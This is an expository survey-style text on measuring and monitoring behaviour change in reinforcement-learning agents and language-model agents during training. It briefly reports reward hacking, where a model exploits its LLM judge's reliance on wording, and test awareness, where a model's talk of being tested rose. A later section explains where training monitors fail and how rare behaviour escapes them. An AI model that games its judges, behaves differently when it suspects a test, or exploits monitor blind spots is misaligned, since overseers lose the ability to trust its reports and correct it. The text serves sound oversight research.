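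In an intervention, researchers deliberately change one thing and record what else changes. Altering the displayed score in Pong, an intervention on the observation, showed that the number influenced the choice of ball, but not which neurons were involved. To find that out, researchers would have to change the neurons' activity directly. In AlphaZero, they could shift a layer's activations so that the king-safety probe's reading indicates more danger, then check whether the program plays more defensive moves. If the reading changes but the moves do not, the program probably does not use the information detected by the probe to choose these moves.

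Researchers can also test an explanation of an agent's behaviour by changing its training. In a button-pressing task with the simulated arm, Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were instead of looking at them. They trained ten new agents with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres at random, and these agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons than ten agents trained with fixed ones. With a second attribution method, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically conclusive. The agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, so the two groups differed in skill as well as attention.

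In ForageWorld, the researchers trained the agent's recurrent network to predict the agent's position as an additional task. Linear probes could estimate from the network's activity where the agent had been and where it would be, up to 50 to 100 steps away, and they became more accurate during training. When the researchers removed the additional task, the probes did no better than chance, but the agents' movement patterns hardly changed. This result makes it harder to treat the probes' accuracy as evidence of memory and planning.

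Without the extra task, the agents performed worse in large arenas, so the position information was probably useful there. But the movement patterns evidently did not require position information that a linear probe could read. The agents may have stored the information in another form or found their way by other means.

To test whether an early signal causes a new strategy, researchers would have to change the signal during training and see whether the strategy arrives earlier or later. CHAIN, the method that penalises churn, comes close to this for the gradient signal, because it makes the gradients for different inputs less alike and usually improves the return. But it also changes how the network learns in other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the gradients. A better comparison would start several copies from the checkpoint just before the kernel's entropy jumps, hold the entropy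 down in half of them, and match the two groups for how much their weights change per update. If both groups began winning at the same time, the jump in entropy would be a sign of learning rather than a cause.

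## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent carries out a task by writing text. Some of the text is reasoning, and some is tool calls, which are commands that a program executes, for example to run a test or search the web. The program returns the result as text, and the model continues until it marks the task as finished or runs out of time. The record of one attempt is called a transcript. Training often rewards the attempt as a whole. In a software-repair task, for example, the reward may be 1 if the repaired software passes its tests and 0 otherwise.

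Action agreement is hard to apply to these agents. A Pac-Man agent has four moves, but a language model can phrase the same search in many ways, and two transcripts that share few words may follow the same plan. Language models can also plan, search and correct themselves before reinforcement learning begins, because they have learned from human writing and often from the recorded work of other agents. Researchers therefore count how often each behaviour occurs in transcripts. A program can count tool calls, but for behaviours that take many forms, such as giving up too early, researchers often use a second language model as a judge.

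### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose two agents each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one by searching the web every time and the other from memory. Their accuracy is the same, but the first would fail if the search tool broke, and the second would fail on questions about last week's news. Counting searches per question would distinguish them.

The training reward can be even less informative than accuracy. Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The paper, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, is a single author's account of runs on one or a few graphics cards.

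It is also possible to compare actions without a list of moves. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, take a fixed set of recorded transcripts and calculate how likely each agent would have been to write each recorded action. If dₜ is the difference between two agents' log-probabilities for the action at step t, then

distance = √(average over steps of (dₜ − average d)²)

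The distance is zero if one agent gives every recorded action twice the probability that the other does, because subtracting the average removes overall differences in confidence. If it gives half of the actions twice the probability and the rest half the probability, the distance is 0.69.

The researchers, from the University of Tokyo and NEC, scored 100 models on 10,388 recorded steps from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Models that were close on this measure tended to act alike when they played, even after the researchers controlled for success rates. In a separate test with eight models, ranking the 28 pairs by distance gave almost the same order as ranking them by directly measured differences in behaviour (rank correlation 0.95). The estimated differences were typically 7.5 times too large, so the method is better for ranking pairs of models than for measuring how much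 their behaviour differs.

Fujikawa and colleagues compared different models rather than checkpoints of one model. But their mathematical guarantee covers only policies that are close together, as successive checkpoints usually are, so their method could work as a language-model version of fixed test states.

### Counting behaviours before and after training

The most detailed counts come from the open project OpenThoughts-Agent. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) started with an eight-billion-weight model that had learned to repair software by imitating a stronger model. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on short Python exercises, with 512 attempts per update. To see what had changed, they ran the model from before this training and a later checkpoint on the same 100 software-repair tasks, three times each.

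| Average per transcript | Before | After | Change | Change relative to text written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word pieces) written by the agent | 4,254 | 6,499 | +53% | |
| Tokens of marked reasoning | 30.3 | 65.4 | +116% | +41% |
| Phrases of self-correction | 0.63 | 1.14 | +81% | +18% |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 | +48% | −2% |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 | +31% | −14% |

The researchers interpret these changes as more exploration. The last column, calculated from their averages, suggests a smaller change. The agent wrote 50% more text, so most counts would have risen anyway. Relative to the amount of text, tool calls became rarer and errors stayed about level. Self-correction and marked reasoning became more common, though marked reasoning was still only about 1% of what the agent wrote.

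The share of successful attempts rose from 19% to 33%. Eighteen tasks went from failure to success and one from success to failure. But among attempts that ended without an error or timeout, the average reward fell from 0.652 to 0.541. The success rate could still rise because many more attempts ended this way, and the figures imply that their share rose from about 29% to 61%. Much of what the agent learned may therefore have been how to avoid errors and timeouts.

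Raoof and colleagues argue that the agent was not simply stopping early to collect reward, because calls declaring the task complete rose from 1.9% to 3.0% of all tool calls. This is weak evidence, since stopping early would also raise that share. The longer transcripts support their conclusion better.

They also had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, compare transcripts from before and after training on 30 tasks. It preferred the later transcript on 25 of them. It labelled 73% of the pairs as having more tool calls after training, and 27% as having fewer calls or a shorter transcript.

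A second run used the same starting model and method but trained on freelance-style tasks. This time tool calls fell by 8% and self-corrections by 59%, and the judge preferred the later transcript in 22 of 30 cases. The researchers conclude that the two runs learned opposite policies. However, self-corrections started at 0.63 per transcript in the first run and 19.7 in the second. Since both runs began with the same model, the test tasks must have been different, apparently software repair in one case and financial research in the other. Testing both trained agents on both sets of tasks would show how much of the contrast comes from training.

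The group also tracked behaviour in four-hour blocks during training. In the first run, the average reward peaked at about 0.51 near update 35 and then collapsed to about 0.13. Reasoning grew longer, tool calls became rarer, and about 80% of attempts ran out of time. Comparing only two checkpoints could miss all of these changes. The researchers say they took their tested checkpoint from before the collapse, although it comes from update 45 of 48.

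When the group repeated the first run with small changes, the average score varied by about two points. The detailed counts come from only one of these runs, so it is unknown how much the behaviour normally varies between runs. Others can check the counts because the group has published its models and data.

### Entropy that rises and falls in cycles

When a language model trains on problems it answers in a single response, such as maths questions, its policy entropy usually falls and stays low. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) found a different pattern in agents that take many steps. The researchers trained several models on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping website, and divided the pattern into three phases.

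In the first phase, entropy falls as the agent learns the required format for tool calls and replaces a wide variety of malformed commands with a smaller set of valid ones. In the second phase, called an eruption, entropy rises sharply and the reward often stalls or drops. In the third, entropy falls while the agent again becomes more likely to produce correct attempts. Then another eruption begins.

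Their explanation is based on overlap between gradients, which also causes churn in game-playing agents. The training method samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward compared with the group's average. It makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. But a failed shopping trip may look almost the same as a successful one, so making it less likely can suppress the successful one too. The average change in the attempts' log-probabilities is proportional to

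Σⱼ Aⱼcⱼ

where Aⱼ is the advantage of attempt j and cⱼ is the average overlap between its gradient and those of the whole group. Take two successes with advantage +1 and two failures with advantage −1. If the overlap is 2 for each success and 3 for each failure, the sum is 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 = −2, so the attempts become less likely on average, and the lost probability goes to other responses. If the overlap for failures drops to 1, the sum is +2.

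An eruption makes the attempts more varied, which reduces their overlap and lets the successful ones recover. As the agent settles on them, its attempts become similar again, and the cycle restarts.

Li and colleagues checked 1,024 transcripts at each of several checkpoints. During eruptions, agents repeated more sentences and more often selected product options that were not on the page. In WebShop, failed attempts overlapped more with the rest of their group just before an eruption than just after it.

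The researchers then added a training penalty, SEAL, that pushes the network's internal representations of correct and incorrect attempts apart. One Llama model, whose success rate had collapsed to 0% in training, reached 79.69% with SEAL. Qwen2.5-7B gained only about three percentage points. These results support the proposed mechanism but do not prove it, because a penalty can stabilise training in other ways, as with CHAIN. The cycle may also not occur in every agent. Verma describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, and lists "entropy collapses, then explodes" as a common failure.

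These cycles complicate comparisons between two checkpoints. If the later one comes from an eruption, it may repeat itself a lot, while one from slightly later in the same run may not. Anyone comparing behaviour before and after training should use several late checkpoints.

### When a rare behaviour takes off

A behaviour can spread only if the agent tries it and is rewarded. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues at the University of Deusto (2026) studied this using a puzzle game simple enough that they could calculate the best decision at every step. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million games each, so they could control exactly how often each behaviour appeared in each model's training games.

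In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but it jams one time in five. In some games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, opens it. If this happens in 5% of games, two failures with the key raise the chance of a changed lock from 5% to 57%, and switching to the hammer becomes the better choice. The researchers made switching rare in the training games, then tested whether reinforcement learning would make it common.

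If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches nothing. What matters is the number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability q and a group has N attempts, then

expected successful groups = sum over groups of [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]

The starting model provides q, so researchers can calculate the expected number before reinforcement learning begins. Across 400 runs, about one in ten learned to switch when this number was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80.

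The formula shows why larger groups can be worse. Suppose there are 102,400 attempts in total, the lock has changed in 5% of problems, and an attempt at one of those problems switches and wins 2% of the time.

| Attempts per group | Groups | Groups with a changed lock | Expected successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 99 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 88 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 58 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 20 |

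With groups of 256, nearly every group with a changed lock contains a success, but there are only 20 such groups. The real runs followed this pattern. Nine of ten learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256.

In most runs, the agent learned to switch for either all nine of the tested pairs of obstacles and tools or none of them. Of 210 runs, 138 ended with an agent that switched for none, 53 with one that switched for all nine, and 19 with one that switched for only some. An average over runs would therefore be misleading. An average switching rate of 40%, for example, would probably mean that some agents nearly always switched and the others almost never did.

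When switching was too rare for any run to learn it, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the models four or eight times as much training. Fifteen of 20 runs then learned to switch, and their fitted curve predicted 15.1. They fitted the curve to all 400 runs, apparently including these 20, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of new runs would be. In a further 910 runs with different settings, counting successful groups still predicted the outcome better than counting attempts or problems, but the number of successful groups needed for an even chance of learning to switch changed. With a lower learning rate, for example, runs needed two to three times as many.

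The largest of these models has 85 million weights. The researchers could not run the full test on a seven-billion-weight model because it did not play whole games reliably. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) provides a rough check at a larger scale, using models that were given a few examples of physical mechanisms and then trained by reinforcement learning. In all 22 cases where a model's chance of success after the examples was at least 2% per attempt, it went on to learn the mechanism. Below 0.5%, the starting chance did not predict the outcome. The researchers identified this pattern only after the experiment, and the replication with an eight-billion-weight model did not meet its preregistered criterion.

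### Forecasting how fast a behaviour spreads

The number of successful groups predicts whether a behaviour will take off, but not how common it will be at a given time. For that, one can use the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how a type's share of a population grows when it reproduces faster than average. Here the population is the agent's attempts, and reward takes the place of reproduction:

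dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

where x is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, f is their average reward and f̄ is the average over all attempts. If s is the difference in average reward between attempts with the behaviour and attempts without it, the equation becomes

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)

and its solution is

x / (1 − x) = [x₀ / (1 − x₀)] × exp(st)

where x₀ is the starting share. The odds of the behaviour grow exponentially, at a rate set by its advantage s. The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so researchers have to estimate it from part of a run.

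Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that suits this calculation. To stop its language model Beam from guessing, the company gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. On questions the model would guess right only 10% of the time, declining has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the model at first declines 2% of these questions, the odds of declining start at 1 to 49, so declining reaches 50% when exp(0.4t) = 49, or t = 9.7. The table also shows results for half the advantage or a much lower initial rate of declining.

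| Time | Start 2%, advantage 0.4 | Start 2%, advantage 0.2 | Start 0.02%, advantage 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 13% | 5% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 53% | 13% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 89% | 29% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 98% | 53% | 37% |

Halving a behaviour's advantage doubles the time it takes to reach any given level, whereas making it 100 times rarer at the start adds only a fixed delay of 11.5 time units. According to the equation, any behaviour with an advantage eventually takes over, however rare it is at first.

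The puzzle experiments show where the replicator equation fails. It assumes an unlimited supply of attempts, so even the rarest behaviour earns some reward. In a real run, a rare behaviour may never appear in a successful attempt, and rewards for the usual behaviour then make the rare one even rarer. In the puzzle runs where switching never became common, training reduced its already small probability by a quarter to a half. The equation's forecasts therefore make sense only once the expected number of successful groups is high enough.

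Reflection AI tried to address this problem. Its model rarely declined to answer at first, so before starting reinforcement learning, the company trained it on examples, about two-thirds of which were refusals to guess. For reinforcement learning, it chose questions on which the model's attempts earned different rewards. The company reports that confident errors became less common during training, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly stable. Outside firms tested Beam for security weaknesses and reward hacking before its release, but those tests do not verify these results.

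Even with enough attempts, real training may not follow the equation's timing. The equation is exact for natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for how changes in the weights affect the probabilities. With an ordinary gradient step and two options, the log-odds change in proportion to s x(1 − x) instead of s. They change about 13 times more slowly when the share x is 2% than when it is 50%, so the equation can forecast changes in rare behaviours much too early.

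The advantage s is also hard to estimate from transcripts. Agents may correct themselves more on difficult tasks, so comparing average rewards can make self-correction look harmful. Comparing attempts at the same task helps, but a behaviour can still spread because it accompanies a useful one. Tool errors rose by 48% in the OpenThoughts-Agent run, presumably because the agent made more tool calls and not because errors earned reward.

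### How far to trust judges and stated reasons

A judge's mistakes can distort both the level of a behaviour and its trend. If the judge detects a share h of real cases and wrongly flags a share w of the rest, then

reported share = hx + w(1 − x)

If a classifier flags 90% of the transcripts that contain a behaviour (h) and 5% of those that don't (w), a behaviour that occurs in 2% of transcripts appears to occur in 6.7%, and most of the flags are false. If the true share rises to 20%, the reported share is 22%, so a tenfold increase looks like a roughly threefold one. Researchers can correct for this by having people label a sample of transcripts to estimate h and w.

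The correction fails if the error rates change during training. In the example, if the agent's style changes so that the judge wrongly flags 15% of ordinary transcripts, the reported share rises from 6.7% to 16.5% even though the behaviour hasn't changed. This risk is greatest when the agent earns reward from the same judge. Reflection AI first used a five-level reward that depended partly on how confident an answer sounded, and the model learned to exploit the judge's reliance on wording. The company then switched to the three-level reward and rewrote the judge's instructions.

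The company had a similar problem when training the model to be helpful in conversation. In the first version, the score rose early and then collapsed as the model exploited its judge. Every two weeks, the company collected human ratings of responses from the latest checkpoints and used them to recalibrate its judges. The ratings also showed that covering every part of a request mattered most for the early, weaker checkpoints, while staying focused mattered more for later ones. A judge that matched human opinion at the start could therefore become less accurate even if the agent had not learned to exploit it.

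Changing a judge's instructions to recalibrate it can also make the reported share jump, even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this by saving the transcripts and regrading all of them with one version of the judge. Reflection AI did this for a chart of how the model answered questions over training. It also tested every tenth checkpoint on 600 questions from a public benchmark, using a separate judge, which is a better check than the judge that supplied the reward.

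The reasoning in an agent's transcripts may have little to do with the actions that follow, even though it seems to offer a more direct view of why the agent acts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that talk of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Counts like this measure what a model writes. A model could mention a test without changing its behaviour, or respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

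Researchers could separate these possibilities by cutting off a transcript just after the agent writes that it is probably in a test, then letting the agent continue many times both with and without that sentence. If its behaviour differs between the two versions, the sentence affects what it does. Otherwise the sentence probably makes little difference, although the agent may still be reacting to whatever prompted the sentence. To test for that, the researchers would have to change the task itself, for example by replacing an obviously fictional company name with a realistic one, and check whether the agent's actions change.

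## Using these measures to watch a training run

Someone watching a training run, unlike someone analysing it afterwards, has only the checkpoints saved so far and must decide whether the latest reading is unusual enough to act on. Most behavioural measures can serve as monitors if the team decides in advance which observations to test, what counts as normal, how large a departure sets off an alarm, and how to respond.

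### Setting up a monitor

Suppose a team is training a game-playing agent and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. The team collects 1,000 fixed test states, preferably from several checkpoints of an earlier run, since an untrained agent may never get past the first room. It scores critical states separately, because an overall average can hide a change in them. It also holds back a second set of observations to check whether an alarm also occurs on states the monitor did not use.

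To set the baseline, the team picks a reference checkpoint from a stretch of training in which the strategy seems steady, and records how often later checkpoints from that stretch agree with it. Churn alone keeps agreement well below 100%, so the team should skip the first few comparisons and wait for agreement to level off. In some games it never levels off, and agreement with a fixed reference keeps falling even though the strategy stays the same. Comparing checkpoints a fixed number of updates apart avoids this problem, but a change of strategy then appears only as a brief dip in agreement.

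If the baseline scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a simple rule is to sound an alarm when a score falls more than three standard deviations below the average, which means below 64%.

An alarm only shows that the agent's behaviour has probably changed. Training is supposed to change it, so many alarms in a healthy run will mark progress. The team should therefore start with steps that take little effort, such as saving checkpoints more often, repeating the test on the reserve set and watching some episodes. Pausing the run makes sense if these steps reveal a problem, or if the agent could do damage while people investigate. If the change is harmless, the team chooses a new reference checkpoint and records a new baseline.

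### The cumulative-sum test

A limit on single scores is slow to catch a small but lasting drop. Change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for deciding when a series has shifted by more than its usual noise, offers better tools. One of the simplest is the cumulative-sum test, which engineers have long used to monitor factory production. It adds up small shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (m − k) − xₜ)

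Here xₜ is the latest score, m is the baseline average and k is an allowance for noise, usually half the smallest drop worth detecting. The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. While behaviour is steady, most scores are above m − k, so the sum keeps returning to zero. If the average score falls by more than k and stays there, the sum rises.

The scores below are invented. The baseline average is 70, the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 8, all in percentage points.

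| Checkpoint | Agreement with reference | 69 − agreement | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 68 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 72 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 67 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 66 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 68 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 65 | 4 | 10 (alarm) |
| 9 | 67 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 66 | 3 | 15 |

The sum passes the threshold at checkpoint 8. No single score is below 64%, so the simple rule would never have triggered an alarm.

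A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. If the scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average waiting times are approximately:

| Alarm rule | Checkpoints between false alarms | Checkpoints to detect a 2-point drop | Checkpoints to detect a 6-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum above 6 | 120 | 6 | 1.8 |
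| sum above 8 | 340 | 8 | 2.2 |
| sum above 10 | 930 | 10 | 2.6 |
| single score below 64% | 740 | 44 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 10, the cumulative sum gives fewer false alarms than the single-score rule and detects a small drop about four times as fast. For a large drop, the single-score rule is slightly faster, so it can make sense to run both.

Real training runs will produce more false alarms than this. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so a score that is low by chance tends to be followed by another low one, and the sum grows. Overestimating the baseline also causes more false alarms. A baseline averaged from 20 scores has a standard error of about 0.45 points. If the team's estimate is too high by that amount, a threshold of 10 gives a false alarm about every 170 checkpoints instead of every 930.

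Watching several measures increases the number of false alarms. A measure that gives one false alarm per 930 checkpoints will average about half a false alarm over 500 checkpoints, so ten such measures will average about five. The best way to find the real rate is to apply the whole procedure to earlier runs and count the alarms in stretches where the strategy did not change.

### Which checkpoints to examine

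The cumulative sum also gives an estimate of when the change began, which is just after the sum was last zero. In the example, the sum triggers the alarm at checkpoint 8, but the change probably happened between checkpoints 4 and 5. Comparing checkpoints 7 and 8 would therefore show two versions of the new strategy. It is safer to start with checkpoints 4 and 8, which should lie on either side of the change even if the estimate is slightly off, and then compare checkpoints that are closer together.

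Narrowing the search this way matters because many interpretability tools, such as LLC estimates, are too slow to run on every checkpoint. Researchers can list the test states on which the two checkpoints disagree, rank them by how much the disagreement affects the outcome, and calculate attributions for those states in both networks. If the later network responds more strongly to some object, they can move or remove it and see whether the agent's action changes.

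They can also restart training from checkpoint 4 and save a copy every 50 updates. If the new strategy appears again, they can tell more precisely when it emerges. If it does not, chance probably played a large part in its first appearance. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe the general idea of using learning dynamics as an interpretability tool to help find when mechanisms form.

### A cyber agent that settled on one action

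One published training run shows what such a monitor might have to detect. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn to attack computer networks in Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim. An agent starts with limited access and earns reward for taking over more machines. The largest network had 500 machines in a chain that alternated between Linux and Windows. Taking over a machine reveals the login details for the next one, and some actions lead into traps.

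The researchers trained a PPO agent on this network for 50 episodes. They tracked its policy entropy and its confidence, measured as the gap between the network's highest and second-highest action scores. They also recorded the dominant action in each episode, the one with the highest average probability.

| Episodes | Dominant action | Policy entropy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 18 | changes rapidly | high | volatile but improving |
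| about 18 to 27 | action 6, an SSH connection | collapses from episode 19 | reportedly still improving during the collapse |
| 28 to 50 | action 11, a Git connection | close to zero | gets worse or stagnates |

Goel and colleagues conclude that the collapse in entropy gave early warning because it came before any decline in performance. They write in the text that the return then deteriorated, but in a figure caption they describe it as stagnating. They do not report how many episodes passed between the collapse and this change in return.

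Entropy registered the loss of variety in the agent's behaviour but gave no advance warning of it, since entropy began to fall around episode 18 or 19, just as the dominant action stopped fluctuating. The dominant action changed once more at episode 28, after the collapse. Low entropy did not predict that change and, if anything, suggested that the agent would stay with action 6. Entropy may have given some warning about the return, but acting on it would have required a threshold chosen beforehand. Goel and colleagues give no threshold and do not report how often entropy falls in the same way during successful runs.

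Entropy probably falls quite often, since an agent that has learned the best action in every state also has zero entropy. The researchers list falling entropy as a sign of normal convergence, and they describe PPO's growing preference for the Git connection as convergence on a critical action for moving through the network. Their account of the collapse seems to describe only one training run.

A constant dominant action does not settle the matter either. An agent could choose the Git connection in 40% of states and suitable alternatives in the rest, and the Git connection would still be dominant in every episode. A better test compares the entropy within each state with the entropy of the agent's overall mix of actions:

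dependence on the observation = entropy of the overall mix − average entropy within states

This difference is the mutual information between observation and action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With 15 available actions, as in this network, it separates three invented agents:

| Agent | Average entropy within states | Entropy of overall mix | Difference |
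|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, chooses at random | 2.71 | 2.71 | 0 |
| Skilled, uses five actions equally often, each in the right states | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Locked onto one action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall mix of actions can distinguish the skilled agent from the one locked into a single action, which policy entropy cannot do. If the cyber agent did repeat a single action, it could not have got far along a chain that requires different exploits on different machines.

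Another experiment in the paper is a cleaner test, because the researchers caused the change and so knew when it happened. They trained a value-based agent on a 12-machine network. After about 15,000 training batches, they disabled its favourite action, a probe for Linux machines. After about 21,000, they disabled its new favourite, the Git connection. They tracked the size of the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the agent's value estimate and what the next step suggests it should have been:

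TD error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. The average error rose about sevenfold after the first change and less after the second, and each time it soon returned to its earlier level. Reward dipped only briefly, so the error was a much clearer sign that something had happened.

Setting a threshold would still be difficult. On the 500-machine network, a similar agent's average TD error spiked several times between about 9,000 and 18,000 batches, although nobody had disabled anything. Goel and colleagues suggest that the agent was finding new routes and then learning unstably from those experiences. An alarm calibrated on the small network might therefore have sounded repeatedly on the large one.

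### Bipredictability as an alternative to reward

The TD error is available only to someone with access to the agent's value estimates. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a measure that needs only a record of observations and actions. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *Beyond Reward*, develop it further as a monitor for deployed agents. They call it bipredictability:

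P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

S is the observation, A is the action and S′ is the next observation. H is entropy, here in bits. The numerator is the mutual information between the pair (S, A) and S′.

P cannot exceed 0.5. The mutual information is at most H(S) + H(A) and at most H(S′). These two add up to the denominator, so the smaller one is at most half of it.

Both papers use this denominator in their equations, leaving out H(A) for systems that take no actions. However, *Beyond Reward* defines P in a figure caption as a share of the joint entropy H(S, A, S′), which counts shared information only once. P could reach 1 under that definition, so any reported value of P should come with its formula.

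A hypothetical robot on a ring of four cells shows how the measure behaves. The robot is equally likely to be in any cell, and normally steps left or right at random. Forward uncertainty, H(S′|S, A), is how uncertain the next cell is, given the current cell and the action. Backward uncertainty, H(S, A|S′), is how uncertain the previous cell and action are, given the next cell.

| Robot | H(S) | H(A) | H(S′) | Mutual information | P | Forward uncertainty | Backward uncertainty |
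|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty motor, ignores the chosen direction | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| Always steps right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The motor fault halves P. If the robot earns reward just for moving, its reward stays the same. But P is highest for the robot that always steps right, because repeating one action makes everything predictable. A monitor therefore has to watch for increases as well as decreases, and a high value does not mean that the agent is doing well. (With the joint entropy as the denominator, the normal robot would score 0.67 instead of 0.40.)

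Hafez and colleagues found an average P of 0.33 in trained agents and about 0.48 in a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions. They interpret the lower figure as a result of being able to act. Some of the difference follows from the formula, since varied actions add H(A) to the denominator. They also sorted each of the pendulum's variables into 16 ranges but each of the agents' into only three, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

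To test the monitor, the researchers used 21 agents trained with SAC or PPO to make a simulated cheetah run. They froze the agents' networks and ran each agent for 50 episodes, introducing a fault at the 15th. The eight faults included noise in the observations or motors, a push on the body and a 10% increase in gravity. The monitor calculated P, forward uncertainty, backward uncertainty and the difference between the two uncertainties over 300-step windows that started 50 steps apart. It raised an alarm if any of the four moved more than three standard deviations from its pre-fault average. A comparison monitor applied the same rule to reward.

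| | Bipredictability and related measures | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected, out of 168 trials | 89.3% | 44.0% |
| Median delay | 42 windows (2,100 steps) | 184 windows (9,200 steps) |

These results don't show how much better the new monitor is, because it had four chances to raise an alarm and reward had only one. Each measure alone detected 69% to 73% of faults, still well above the 44% for reward. But even a fault-free agent will sometimes cross the threshold by chance.

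The 36 episodes after the fault contain 36,000 steps, or 120 non-overlapping windows. A normally distributed measure is more than three standard deviations from its average 0.27% of the time, so in roughly 28% of healthy runs it would do so at least once in 120 windows. With four independent measures, the figure would be about 73%. The monitor's four measures are closely related, which lowers this figure, but its overlapping windows provide more chances for a false alarm.

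The comparison would be fair if both monitors had the same false-alarm rate. Researchers could run each agent for 50 episodes with no fault, adjust the two thresholds until they gave the same number of false alarms, and then compare detection rates. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do a dedicated false-positive analysis. They cite their earlier work on image-recognition networks, which detected noise with 90% accuracy and no false positives, but those networks were not reinforcement learning agents. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* also reports that the researchers excluded five of the 21 agents from the detection results because their baselines were unstable, yet the 168 trials amount to exactly eight for each of the 21.

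False alarms would be harder to avoid during training, because learning changes the agent's actions and the situations it visits, both of which affect P. With a frozen agent, any lasting change in P must come from outside the network. The team would need to set a new baseline after every substantial improvement, or pause at each checkpoint and test a frozen copy under fixed conditions.

### What a monitor can miss

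Even a well-calibrated monitor can miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 100 episodes has about a 10% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 episodes. If the behaviour persists, a team can collect that many by pooling 100 episodes from each of 30 checkpoints, provided it records every unusual event and not just the averages.

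Averages over test states can also hide important changes in behaviour. If a new strategy changes the action only in the five of 1,000 states where the agent can exploit a bug in the game, agreement falls by half a percentage point. Scoring critical states separately helps only if someone has recognised the risk beforehand.

A monitor based on fixed test states also can't show how the agent behaves in situations those states leave out, such as scattered cheese in the mouse's room. As the agent reaches new parts of its environment, the team should add observations from those parts but keep scoring the original set separately, so that a change in the mix of test states isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.

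With a checkpoint every 1,000 updates and a cumulative-sum threshold of 8, the monitor would take about 8,000 updates on average to detect a 2-point drop. The tests would also miss any behaviour that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints. Logs of the training episodes cover the time between checkpoints, and counting actions or tool calls in them takes little computation. But these counts also change when the agent meets different situations, so they work best alongside fixed tests.

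The size of each test limits its precision. If a team tests a language model on 600 questions at each checkpoint, a behaviour occurs in 20% of answers, and the answers vary independently, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. A three-standard-deviation rule would then detect only changes of about five points or more. Testing more often would detect changes sooner but would not make each result more precise.

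An agent may also gain an ability without using it in any of the tests. Comparing preferred actions shows what the agent chooses under the test conditions, not everything it could do if another action were rewarded. A team worried about a particular ability therefore needs tasks that require it, and must repeat them often enough to keep up with the agent's progress. If the agent can reach real computer systems during training, it might use a new ability before the next test, so limits on its access must not depend on a test detecting the ability first.
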